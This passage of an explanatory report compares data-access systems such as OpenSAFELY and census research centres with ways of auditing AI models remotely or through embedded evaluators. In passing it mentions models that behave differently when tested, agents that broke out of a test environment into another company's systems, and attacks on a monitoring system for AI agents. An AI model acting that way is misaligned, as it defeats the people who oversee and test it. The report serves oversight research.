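# Sending code to data: what research data centres, OpenSAFELY and OpenMined's pilots teach about auditing AI models remotely

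## How analysts study data they may not take away, and why model auditors want the same

Code-to-data is a way to study something that its holder will not release. The analyst sends a program to run where the protected data or model is held, and only checked results come back. Health services and statistical offices use this arrangement, or close variants, for medical records, tax files and confidential survey answers. Outside auditors of artificial intelligence have recently asked for something similar, because the companies that build the leading models do not want to hand over copies.

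OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on the records of general practices in England, is a good example of the process. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many adults with asthma had a flu vaccination last winter, by age and region. According to the Bennett Institute, the Oxford group behind the platform, she starts on her own computer with dummy data, which are invented records with the same structure as the real ones. She writes code to select the patients and variables she needs, then more code, in a language such as R or Python, to turn them into a table. Once all the code runs on the dummy data, she uploads it to GitHub, a website for sharing software, and presses a button to submit it. The platform runs the code on the real records, in the data centres where they are already stored, and adds the job to a public log.

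She never sees a patient's record. She sees only the finished table and a log of any errors, through a secure connection. If she wants the table for a paper, she asks for its release, and at least two trained people check it for disclosive output, meaning any result that could reveal protected information, alone or combined with other results. A cell showing a single asthmatic over ninety in a small district would be an obvious candidate. Once the checkers are satisfied, the table leaves the secure environment, though many tables are never released.

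### Seeing the records, or only the results

In a strict code-to-data system, the researcher never sees the data file. People often confuse this with an older arrangement, the research data centre, because both check outputs at the end. A research data centre is a secure facility or remote desktop where approved researchers work on confidential records and may remove only checked results. A researcher there can open the file, notice that some birth dates lie in the future, and fix her code accordingly.

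OpenSAFELY deliberately gives researchers no extracts of pseudonymised records (records with the direct identifiers removed or replaced), even inside the secure environment, because such records can often still be traced to a particular person. According to the Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY*, developers at the companies that supply the practices' record systems can access the raw records, a small number of OpenSAFELY staff can access pseudonymised ones, and researchers can access only aggregated results.

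A research data centre has to trust its analysts, who read confidential material and could remember it or write it down. Strict code-to-data requires less trust, but analysts have to foresee problems they would have noticed by glancing at the file.

Both families belong to a wider range of options that also includes publishing the asset outright and letting outsiders query it through an API (application programming interface), a set of functions that outside programs can call over a network. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* compares these options for AI audits. They are listed below from most to least freedom for the analyst.

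| Arrangement | What the analyst gets | Which questions the analyst can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | A full copy | Any, with almost no way for the owner to enforce limits |
| On-site work | Sight of the asset, under supervision | Nearly any, with checks on what leaves |
| Submitted code | A mock version to write code on, then approved results | Any that the custodian agrees to run |
| Fixed API | The results of ready-made functions | Only those the custodian has built in |

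The custodian is the organisation that holds the asset and runs or allows the analysis. A fixed API suits custodians whose users all ask similar questions. OpenMined points out that when every user brings a new kind of question, the custodian has to keep hiring engineers to extend the API. Submitted code avoids this because the auditor writes the new function, and the custodian only has to read it and decide whether to allow it.

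OpenMined builds PySyft, software for this purpose, so it has a stake in its view that submitted code combines the best of the other options. Its tutorial also audits only a log of users and the predictions they received, leaving the harder task of auditing the model itself to later instalments. Such a log is a table of records about people, which code-to-data systems already handle.

### The Five Safes

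A custodian who thinks about opening up an asset has several worries at once, and tends to fix on one of them, such as the law or the IT. The Five Safes framework separates them. It dates from 2003, when it served to describe a research data centre at the UK's Office for National Statistics, and it has since spread to statistical agencies around the world. Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, in *Five Safes*, attach a question to each heading, in substance these:

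- **People:** will these researchers use the data properly?
- **Projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data?
- **Settings:** does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- **Data:** how much could the records themselves disclose?
- **Outputs:** are the statistical results non-disclosive?

The word "safe" is slightly misleading, because Desai and colleagues treat each heading as a scale. "Safe data" refers to how risky the data are and does not mean that they are harmless. They want custodians to answer each question separately, so that whether a project is proper does not depend on the building it happens in, and then to judge the five answers together. A file on a public website needs very safe data, because nobody controls the people, the projects or the settings. OpenSAFELY holds detailed, and therefore risky, records on more than 58 million people, and compensates mainly through its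 settings and its checks on outputs.

All five questions guard against a careless or dishonest analyst, but none addresses a careless or dishonest custodian, who might run different code from what the analyst submitted, or run the submitted code on a different file.

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) offers a broader vocabulary that also covers that case. It says a system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces prior decisions about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. The paper divides this task into five parts and explains them with a letter. The envelope provides input privacy, because the post office can carry the message without reading it. The writer provides output privacy by leaving out anything that would let the recipient deduce more than the writer intended. The signature provides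 input verification by tying the letter to its sender, and a wax seal provides output verification by revealing any tampering on the way. Flow governance concerns who can change these arrangements, and in the analogy the letter travels in a safe whose combination only the recipient knows.

Trask and colleagues also name the obstacles. Whoever receives a copy of some information controls its further use (the copy problem). Sharing one fact often means sharing others, as when a driver's licence shown as proof of age also reveals an address (the bundling problem). An overseer who inspects everything on the public's behalf might misuse it too (the recursive oversight problem). *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) applies the scheme to AI and adds an edit problem, in which whoever stores the information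 can alter it before passing it on without the recipient being able to tell. An auditor would therefore want proof of which version of a model ran and that its owner left the evaluation code alone.

### What there is to see inside a model

A language model is essentially a file of billions of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. When a user types a prompt, software converts the text into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights to produce new ones. These intermediate numbers, called activations, change with every input, while the weights stay the same. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each word or word fragment that could come next.

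A gradient measures how much a chosen quantity, usually the model's error on an example, would change if a particular weight or activation changed slightly. Developers train models by repeatedly computing gradients and using them to adjust the weights. An auditor can use gradients to search efficiently for inputs that defeat a safeguard.

An auditor with access to a model's activations can train a probe, a small separate program that estimates some property of the model from what the auditor can observe. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained probes to detect lies in four open models with roughly 24 to 72 billion weights each. They used replies already labelled as honest or lies, and fitted small neural networks to predict the label from the reply's text, the word probabilities, or the activations of successive layers. They then tested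 the probes on examples not used in training. Because such a probe only reads activations and doesn't change them, it can show that a layer's activations differ between lies and honest replies, but not that the difference affects what the model writes.

Patching tests whether activations in a given layer affect the model's answer. The auditor runs the model on a prompt that yields a true answer and saves the layer's activations. The auditor then runs the model on a prompt that yields a false answer, substituting the saved activations at the same place. If the answer changes from false to true, the saved activations helped determine it.

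To steer a model, the auditor adds a vector, v, to its activations instead of replacing them. A common way to compute v is to subtract the average activation over dishonest replies from the average over honest ones. While the model generates text, the auditor changes the layer's activation h to h + αv, where α sets the strength of the steering, and watches how the replies change.

Auditors want these tools partly because a model's behaviour in a test can mislead. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists several reasons why testing the finished model is not enough, including evaluation awareness, where some models behave differently when a situation looks like a test. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, also argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is still using a model internally, before outsiders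 normally see it. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was seeking to become an embedded evaluator itself, though the point about tests does not depend on that interest.

### How deep outsiders may go

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send queries and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written-out reasoning or replies from a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as logits and some activations, and lets evaluators fine-tune the model (train it further) on their own data. With white-box access, evaluators can view and change activations and gradients, and fine-tune the model towards an objective they choose.

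Under this scheme, an auditor could train some probes with grey-box access but would need white-box access for patching and steering, because these change the model's computation. Definitions of the boundary vary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts full activations as white-box, along with the weights and architecture. In the broadest usage, white-box access means any ability to read or change weights, activations and gradients, either directly or through code that the custodian runs.

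In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They regard it as the riskiest level of access because activations and gradients help a recipient reverse-engineer the model and could let them recover internal parameters or even weights. Someone who sees enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can begin to work out its parameters. The copy problem makes such a loss hard to undo, since a stolen copy of the weights works as well as the original.

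When Apollo announced a pilot at OpenAI, the grounds it gave for withholding information were much less specific than the researchers' account of the danger. Apollo said OpenAI can withhold information because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

Researchers have proposed ways round the security objection, of the same two kinds as the systems for medical records. Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022) raised the possibility of a cloud interface that gives approved researchers deeper access to a model than ordinary users get. Casper and colleagues' *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes "de facto" white-box access, a code-to-data approach in which auditors run white-box analyses through an API while the weights stay on the developer's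 servers. It also describes secure rooms at the developer's premises where auditors work on the model directly, which amounts to a research data centre.

Practice has so far moved towards the second family. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work within OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access", and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site. Goodfire, which specialises in reading models' internals, may get closest to white-box work. But ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the main audience for Goodfire's findings is OpenAI's own researchers, which is unusual for an audit.

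### Where a model differs from a file of patients

Much of the protection for patients comes from hiding individuals in groups, so a checker can look for a cell with too few people in it. Model weights are not records about people and have no such unit to count. The developer wants to protect the whole model, and a result can reveal part of it without revealing anything about a person. Casper and colleagues think that sharing a small subset of the weights would pose little risk, but that sharing the products of weights and the activations that feed into them might let someone reconstruct the parameters. A checker who judged each item by how sensitive it sounds could easily release the wrong one. Personal data are still a concern, because outsiders have extracted training data from models through ordinary APIs, as Goyal and colleagues note.

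The custodian of a model is usually the party under audit. NHS England, which approves OpenSAFELY projects, may dislike a finding about vaccination rates, but a study of asthmatics does not investigate NHS England itself. Desai and colleagues treat research that criticises the data owner as one of the harder cases in approving projects, but for an AI developer it is the normal case. The power to approve a project, read the code and check the results protects patients in a health service, but it also gives an AI developer a say over what the public learns about its product.

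OpenAI already uses that power. Its communications and legal team had to review and approve the assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published in June. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

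## Vetting the people and the projects

Before any code runs, a custodian has to decide whom to admit and for what purpose. The admission procedure at the US government's Federal Statistical Research Data Centers relies little on trust, and parts of it now have counterparts inside AI companies.

### Joining the Census Bureau for one project

Suppose an economist needs the confidential records of individual firms to study how small manufacturers respond when energy prices rise. Under the Census Bureau's *Research Proposal Guidelines* (2026), she starts by picking datasets from an online catalogue and requesting access to each, preferably after talking to the administrator of a nearby centre. Then she writes a proposal. Under the 2020 guidelines, this included a project description, an abstract and a benefits statement, and researchers could expect to write several drafts, especially of the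 benefits statement.

The Bureau reviews the proposal for scientific merit, feasibility, risk of disclosure and whether it really needs non-public data. It also considers how the project would benefit the Bureau. Other agencies may also have to agree. For example, business records often include tax information, so the Internal Revenue Service would probably review this proposal.

The benefit test follows from Title 13 of the U.S. Code, which governs the census and reserves individual records for the Bureau's own sworn staff. The Bureau can therefore admit an outsider only by making her a kind of staff member, and her project has to count as the Bureau's work. She might meet the test by documenting errors in a survey or finding a better way to link a firm's records from one year to the next.

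Once her project is approved, the researcher applies for Special Sworn Status. The Census Bureau's *Restricted-Use Data Application Process* describes a background investigation and fingerprinting, followed by an oath of confidentiality. At the Central Plains centre (CPRDC) in Nebraska, she makes a sworn statement before a notary and becomes a temporary, unpaid employee of the Bureau, according to the centre's *Guidelines and Access Information*.

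The oath binds her for life. Under *13 USC 214*, a sworn person who publishes or communicates protected information faces a fine of up to $5,000, up to five years in prison, or both. An archived Census Bureau page lists the maximum fine as $250,000, which matches a general federal statute that allows fines up to that amount for any felony.

### The British version

The UK also vets researchers and projects, but it doesn't make the researchers employees. The Digital Economy Act 2017 lets public authorities disclose data for research in the public interest only if the UK Statistics Authority has accredited both the people and the research, as ONS's *Digital Economy Act 2017* explains. That document is a consultation on changing the accreditation criteria, and the consultation closed in October 2026.

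The organisation that prepares the data needs accreditation too. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act*, this processor must first remove identifying details, then provide the data in a secure environment and check anything that leaves it. Researchers take Safe Researcher Training, according to ADR UK's *Accredited researcher with an approved project* (2024), and their names go on a public register. Three members of a Research Accreditation Panel consider each project, and the UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* requires at least one of them to be independent.

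Two differences matter for AI audits. The British test is public interest, so a project need not help the department that supplied the records. That department also does not make the final decision on who is fit to see them, although the separation is incomplete because the Authority oversees the Office for National Statistics, which holds much of the data.

### What an oath adds to technical controls

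Vetting deters misuse, because a researcher who has given her fingerprints and sworn an oath knows that the authorities can find and prosecute her. It also settles in advance who can be held liable for a leak. If a firm's turnover appears in a newspaper, the custodian has a short list of people who could have seen the figure, all of whom have accepted a legal duty to keep it confidential.

A third benefit of vetting is that it lets the custodian's checkers concentrate on accidental disclosures. A dishonest analyst could hide a firm's turnover in the last few decimals of a regression coefficient, and a checker looking for small groups would not notice. Searching every table for hidden codes would take far too long, but a custodian who has investigated the analyst can reasonably accept that risk. This tolerance has a limit, because people who have taken no oath can examine a table once it is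 public.

Vetting does little to prevent accidental disclosures. An honest analyst may release two tables without realising that a reader can subtract one from the other and recover a single firm's figures. Training makes this less likely, but the threat of prison doesn't help analysts spot the problem.

A stolen account defeats vetting more completely, because the background investigation covered the analyst and not the stranger who has her password. This weakness matters more when the asset is a leading AI model, since well-funded thieves have strong reasons to want one and need to copy it only once. Physical access rules and machines that the custodian controls both help. Anthropic and OpenAI both issue their own hardware to evaluators on their premises.

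### Evaluators with desks at the developer

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI developers bring outside evaluators into their companies and give them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Like a sworn researcher, an embedded evaluator works on the custodian's premises, sees confidential material under a duty of secrecy and publishes only what the custodian's rules allow.

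Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter against embedding anyone who has other significant business with the developer.

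On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that a team from METR had begun work with "employee-like access". Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. It has set up three levels of access, described in Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR has the highest level, while SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, has the lowest and may move up later.

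OpenAI's agreements followed in November. The table compares the main published terms at the two companies. Anthropic's terms come from Reuters, Transluce's from its own announcement, and Apollo's from quotations in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi.

| Team and host | Subject | Main limits on access | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
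| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | A narrow scope | Anthropic must approve the text |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models covertly resist control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, data and staff | OpenAI can request redactions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI can request other redactions |

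METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It can request more, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo's evaluators may talk freely only with staff OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to an NPR story in HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. In the same story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation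 has no agreed standards yet and says it expects to deepen these relationships.

So far the public knows much more about the terms than about any findings. METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's August risk report on 20 October and another on 5 November, as part of a series that began before its team moved in. It also reported on a three-week exercise at OpenAI that was separate from the November agreements. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Transluce's team was not due to start until early December.

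### How far the comparison with sworn researchers holds

A sworn researcher commits a specific federal crime if she reveals a record, while embedded evaluators are bound mainly by contracts. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the METR team works under binding agreements and in isolation, so even METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects cannot see its work. An evaluator who sold a model's weights could still go to prison for theft of trade secrets under US law. But that offence requires an intent to benefit someone other than the owner, so a careless remark to a friend would not qualify.

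Developers worry a good deal about where evaluators will work next. A statistical agency loses little if its researchers move to another agency, but an evaluator who has learned how one company trains its models could be very useful to a rival. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes two precautions under discussion: having employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts among its protocols. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR for a similar reason, though it may share details when an assessment requires them.

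A criminal statute for AI auditors modelled on Title 13 would deter leaks, but it could easily deter warnings too. An economist at a research data centre can usually publish her findings, such as an estimate of how manufacturers respond to energy prices, without naming a firm, whereas a model auditor's finding can itself be the secret. A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* notes that Title 13 also keeps census reports out of legal proceedings unless the person or business concerned consents. The same rule for AI audits would let a developer keep evidence of danger out of court.

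The threat of punishment already affects AI company staff who deal with evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. An evaluator who relies on candid staff learns less when they are afraid, even if her own contract is generous.

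### Who should do the vetting

A developer that vets its own auditors can exclude the ones it fears. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and may screen them for security risks, confidentiality problems and conflicts of interest. Those are legitimate grounds, and the Census Bureau sets similar requirements for its researchers, but the Bureau is rarely the party being audited. The benefit test would be the least suitable rule to carry over to AI audits, because a developer could refuse any audit that did not help it. Britain's public-interest test is a better model, provided someone other than the developer applies it.

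Governments could do some of the vetting. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, national authorities vet researchers who want data from large online platforms. In California, AB 1405, a bill that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, would create a public registry of AI auditors. The 2025 version would require auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits mandated by state law, and the agency would take reports of misconduct. This resembles the British register more than Special Sworn Status. It would help the public identify auditors and complain about them, but enrolment would not give auditors access to a developer's models.

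### A small circle of trusted people

Any vetting scheme narrows the pool of researchers. Under the 2020 census guidelines, researchers who had not lived in the US for three years were told to discuss their circumstances with an administrator early on, and doctoral students were asked to involve their advisers. In AI the pool is already small. CNBC describes a handful of groups, mostly non-profits, and both Anthropic and OpenAI list METR. People who hope to be invited back have a reason to be agreeable, and a researcher known for attacking the industry may never be invited at all.

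White-box work arguably needs only a few people, and their trustworthiness matters more than their number. Thousands of outsiders can test a model's behaviour through its ordinary interface, but far fewer know how to patch or steer its activations. Each additional person with that access increases the risk of a leak.

This reply justifies a short list, but not letting the developer write it. The list can also be too short for the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with a company's internal documents. The investigation of the Hugging Face attack supports his argument. According to Mother Jones, the three researchers who conducted it had so much to read that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose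 judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's.

Letting outsiders submit code could ease the shortage. This requires less trust than giving them a desk and a login, so a custodian could accept more of them, including some it would never invite into the building.

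## Writing analysis code without seeing the data or the model

An analyst who submits code has to write it without seeing the records or model it will run on. OpenSAFELY's dummy data work well for catching code that crashes, but much less well for catching code that runs and gives a wrong answer. An auditor who practises on a substitute model has the same problem.

### From a query to a finished job

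The researcher first describes the table she wants in ehrQL (electronic health records query language, which rhymes with "circle"). The two companies whose systems hold England's general practice records organise their databases differently, but, as Nab, Schaffer and colleagues explain in *OpenSAFELY* (2024), the same query works on both. Here is a small one, adapted from OpenSAFELY's *Generate a dummy dataset*, without the opening lines that load the language:

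```
dataset = create_dataset()
dataset.age = patients.age_on("2020-03-31")
dataset.sex = patients.sex
events = clinical_events.sort_by(clinical_events.date)
dataset.first_event_date = events.first_for_patient().date
dataset.define_population((dataset.age > 18) & (dataset.age < 80))
```

This selects people over 18 and under 80 on 31 March 2020, and gives their age, their sex and the date of the first clinical event on their record. When the researcher runs it on her own computer, ehrQL invents ten patients. These are five of the ten in OpenSAFELY's tutorial:

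| patient_id | age | sex | first_event_date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | unknown | 1961-07-26 |
| 3 | 49 | unknown | 1974-02-08 |
| 5 | 23 | intersex | 2000-02-09 |
| 7 | 40 | unknown | |
| 9 | 49 | male | 1971-05-23 |

None of the ten is a woman, and three are intersex, because the software picks at random from the four permitted values for sex, regardless of how common each one is.

OpenSAFELY's *How ehrQL generates dummy data* describes how the software creates a large batch of dummy patients, all with a date of birth and some with a date of death. It then builds a dummy version of every table the query uses, places each event within the patient's lifetime, and fills in any clinical codes the researcher listed in the query. It runs the query on these tables and keeps the patients who match, repeating the process with new batches until it has ten matching patients or 60 seconds have passed.

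Once she has a dummy table, the researcher writes her analysis in R, Python or Stata. She uses a file called project.yaml to list the steps, their order and the files each step produces. She also labels each file by sensitivity. She can ask for the release of a moderately sensitive file, such as a summary table, but no researcher sees a highly sensitive one, such as a table with one row per patient.

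Code that works on one computer often fails on another that has different software versions. Nab and colleagues cite a study in which 74% of R files from a public research archive failed when rerun. OpenSAFELY avoids much of this trouble with Docker containers, which are packages of software with fixed versions. The same container runs on the researcher's laptop and in the data centre. GitHub also runs the whole analysis on dummy data every time the researcher uploads a change. For projects too large to finish within GitHub's six-hour limit, OpenSAFELY's *Controlling which of your project’s actions run in the Github tests* (2025) explains how to test only selected steps.

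Once the tests pass, she chooses which steps to run on the real records and submits them. According to OpenSAFELY's *Jobs site*, the server copies her code into an empty temporary folder, runs it, keeps the declared outputs and a log, and deletes the folder. The same command that generated ten fake patients on her laptop extracts real patients' records on the server. If a step fails, she reads the log inside the secure environment, corrects the code on her own computer and submits it again.

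The public log shows who requested each job and when. Researchers may keep their code private while they develop it, but they must publish it with their results or within 12 months of first running it on real records, whichever comes first. The code needs no privacy check before publication, because researchers who have seen only invented patient records cannot have included real ones in it. Nab and colleagues counted 59 completed OpenSAFELY papers by January 2024, all with public code, compared with less than 0.5% of papers across medical research.

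### Errors that dummy data catch and miss

Testing code on dummy data catches nearly all the errors that would stop a program, such as a misspelt column name, a date that the code treats as a number, or a step that needs a file no earlier step has made. But the real table may have its columns in a different order, so code that selects the third column can pass every test and then analyse the wrong variable.

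Errors of logic are harder to find. An OpenSAFELY training workshop includes a query that should select adults who live in one part of London, identified by an area code, but contains a deliberate mistake. The faulty line checks only whether a patient's area code can be compared with the London one, not whether the two match, so anyone with an area code qualifies. The mistake doesn't show up in the automatic dummy data, because the software finds the London code in the query and gives it to every invented patient. When trainees build their own dummy tables, with four area codes and some patients who have no address, the same query returns people from the wrong areas.

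The software generates fake patients to fit the query, so running the query on them tends to confirm whatever the researcher assumed. She can partly correct for this by writing test patients by hand, each with the answer she expects, though these tests cover only the cases she thinks of. In an example from OpenSAFELY's *How to test your dataset definition*, a patient has asthma prescriptions in 2010, 2020 and June 2023, and the query should find the latest one before the end of March 2023. The test fails unless the query returns the 2020 date.

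Dummy data may also contain clinical codes that match no real diagnosis. Unless the query lists the codes it needs, the software may make up strings in the right format or just use random characters. A script that counts deaths from heart failure by region would then find none in the dummy data, and the researcher could not tell whether the script works.

Real records are also messier than dummy data. OpenSAFELY's *Limitations of native ehrQL dummy data* warns that a real address may have a start date before the patient was born. Dummy patients register with one practice at birth and never leave, so they do not test code written for people who move house. The dummy data also omit patterns found in real records, such as obesity and diabetes tending to occur together, or doctors prescribing statins mostly to people over 50. A regression on dummy data can show that the code runs, but the coefficients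 are meaningless. Nab and colleagues add that dummy data cannot show in advance whether a study is feasible. A researcher may write months of code for a rare disease and then find too few patients to study.

One scientific benefit of writing code blind is that a researcher who cannot see the results as she works has less opportunity to adjust her method until it gives the answer she hoped for. She can still change it after the first real run, but the public log will record the change.

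### More realistic invented records

Synthetic data are invented records that a custodian fits to the real ones so that they share some patterns. An archived NHS page, *Artificial data*, describes a cautious version. The NHS counts how often each value occurs in each column, removes identifiers and suppresses small numbers, then draws a value for every column separately. The resulting records have realistic proportions of men and women and use real diagnosis codes. But because the columns are independent, a five-year-old may appear in the geriatrics department, as *Artificial data* notes.

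A closer fit would be much more useful because it would also reproduce the relationships between columns. The researcher could then estimate how many patients her study would include, or discover that two of her variables are almost the same. But a close fit can also reveal information about real people. If only one person in a district is over 95 and has a particular blood disorder, a closely fitted generator might reproduce that combination. The custodian therefore has to check synthetic records before handing them over, much as it would check results.

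OpenSAFELY's dummy data need no such check, because the software that generates them never uses the patient records. Nab and colleagues chose this design to remove the privacy risk, and they accept that it can make code slower to write and debug. A riskier design would be hard to justify for a platform that lets anyone generate dummy data on their own computer.

### Searching a private training set

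OpenMined and the non-profit research group EleutherAI had an outside evaluator write code to search a language model's training documents without seeing them. EleutherAI hosted the documents and played the role of the AI developer. The evaluator received mock data with the same structure, used it to write and test the search program, and submitted the program through PySyft. EleutherAI could read the code before approving it, and it inspected the matches before releasing a summary.

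The evaluator wanted to know whether the collection contained material on three biological agents: the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, the influenza virus and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). These fairly harmless agents stood in for dangerous ones. The program searched more than 200,000 documents using TF-IDF, a standard method that gives a document a high score when a search term is common in it but rare elsewhere. Most of the documents were ordinary web pages, but the UK's AI Safety Institute had supplied a set rich in material about the three agents.

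In the results below, precision is the share of returned documents that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents that the search returned.

| Search term | Recall | Precision | Share of the collection returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtilis | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.01% |
| influenza | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.03% |
| RSV | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.03% |

On these figures, the RSV search returned about 60 documents, of which about seven were relevant, and missed four or five other relevant ones. EleutherAI suggests that "subtilis" did better because it is written in fewer ways. RSV also stands for the Revised Standard Version of the Bible, which could easily produce false matches in a large collection of web pages.

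EleutherAI's test on mock data had confirmed that the program would run, but had not revealed that nine out of ten RSV matches would be wrong. EleutherAI could calculate this error rate only because it knew which documents were relevant. In a real audit, the evaluator might receive just the number 60 and could not tell how many matches were genuine. EleutherAI concludes that evaluators must measure how well their method performs before they run it remotely.

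An evaluator could do this by hiding known documents in a public collection of web pages and searching for them. She should include difficult cases, such as documents about products and reagents, which made up many of those the searches missed. EleutherAI also suggests that the developer could release a small sample of documents so the evaluator can see what went wrong.

Poor precision matters even for a yes-or-no question, because false alarms alone could make a harmless collection appear to contain dangerous material unless someone reads the matches.

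### Substitutes for a protected model

An auditor who wants to study a model's activations needs a proxy model, a small or public model she can use while writing her code. The main options for a proxy resemble the kinds of invented patient records.

| Proxy | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights in the same shapes as the real ones | Crashes, memory use and running time | Whether the method detects anything, because the model produces nonsense |
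| A small model of the same family | Whether the method works on a related model | Whether the larger model represents the same thing in the same way |
| A public model of similar size | Whether the method works at roughly the right scale | Whether different training has changed the result |

A model with random weights is the closest equivalent of OpenSAFELY's dummy data. If a program is written for activations of 4,096 numbers and the real model produces 5,120, the program will probably crash, and testing it on a random model with the same shape as the real one will reveal the error.

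But the model's dimensions may be secret. OpenSAFELY publishes the layout of its tables, whereas Anthropic withholds its model architecture even from METR's embedded team. A developer could supply a mock model with false dimensions and ask auditors to write code that looks up the true ones when it runs. That would protect the architecture, but auditors couldn't use the mock model to work out how much memory or time the real run needs.

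The other two proxies produce meaningful text, so the auditor can test on them whether a probe detects lies or a steering vector changes the model's answers. She then has to decide how much of what she found is likely to hold in the protected model.

### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

An auditor cannot copy a probe directly from one model into another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) explains that the two models' activations may contain different numbers of values, and that the values do not correspond one to one. The usual solution is to run both models on the same neutral text and fit a rule that converts one set of activations into the other.

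The rule is b ≈ Ma + c, where a is an activation in the small model, b is the matching activation in the protected model, M is a matrix and c is a fixed offset. Under this rule, adding a steering vector v to a corresponds to adding Mv to b, because the offset cancels out. The auditor therefore steers the protected model with Mv.

A probe needs a conversion in the opposite direction. It scores an activation by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching weight in a list, w, and adding up the results. To apply the probe to the protected model, the auditor fits a second rule, a ≈ Nb + d. The converted probe has the weights Nᵀw, where Nᵀ is N with its rows and columns swapped.

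Both rules require activations from the protected model, so an auditor cannot fit them on her own computer. She could submit the small model, her probe and the fitting code together for the custodian to run.

Converting steering vectors from one model to another works some of the time. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors that change the language of a reply from a Gemma model with two billion weights to one with nine billion. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few results in between. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) steered a Llama model with eight billion weights using vectors from models with one and three billion, and in most cases the trends were similar to those of the original vectors. Its method builds the conversion from the weights that turn each model's final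 activations into word scores, so it too needs something from inside the protected model.

Models that share an origin are more promising. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two variants of the seven-billion-weight OLMo 3, one trained to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. It tested whether steering vectors for ten traits helped predict text that each variant wrote while showing the trait. Vectors from either variant helped with text from both, but vectors from a different model family did not reliably help. This suggests that an earlier version of the protected model could be a better proxy than an unrelated model of the same size. All of these successful transfers involved models with at most nine billion weights, so they are limited evidence about much larger ones.

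### Code that transfers and findings that do not

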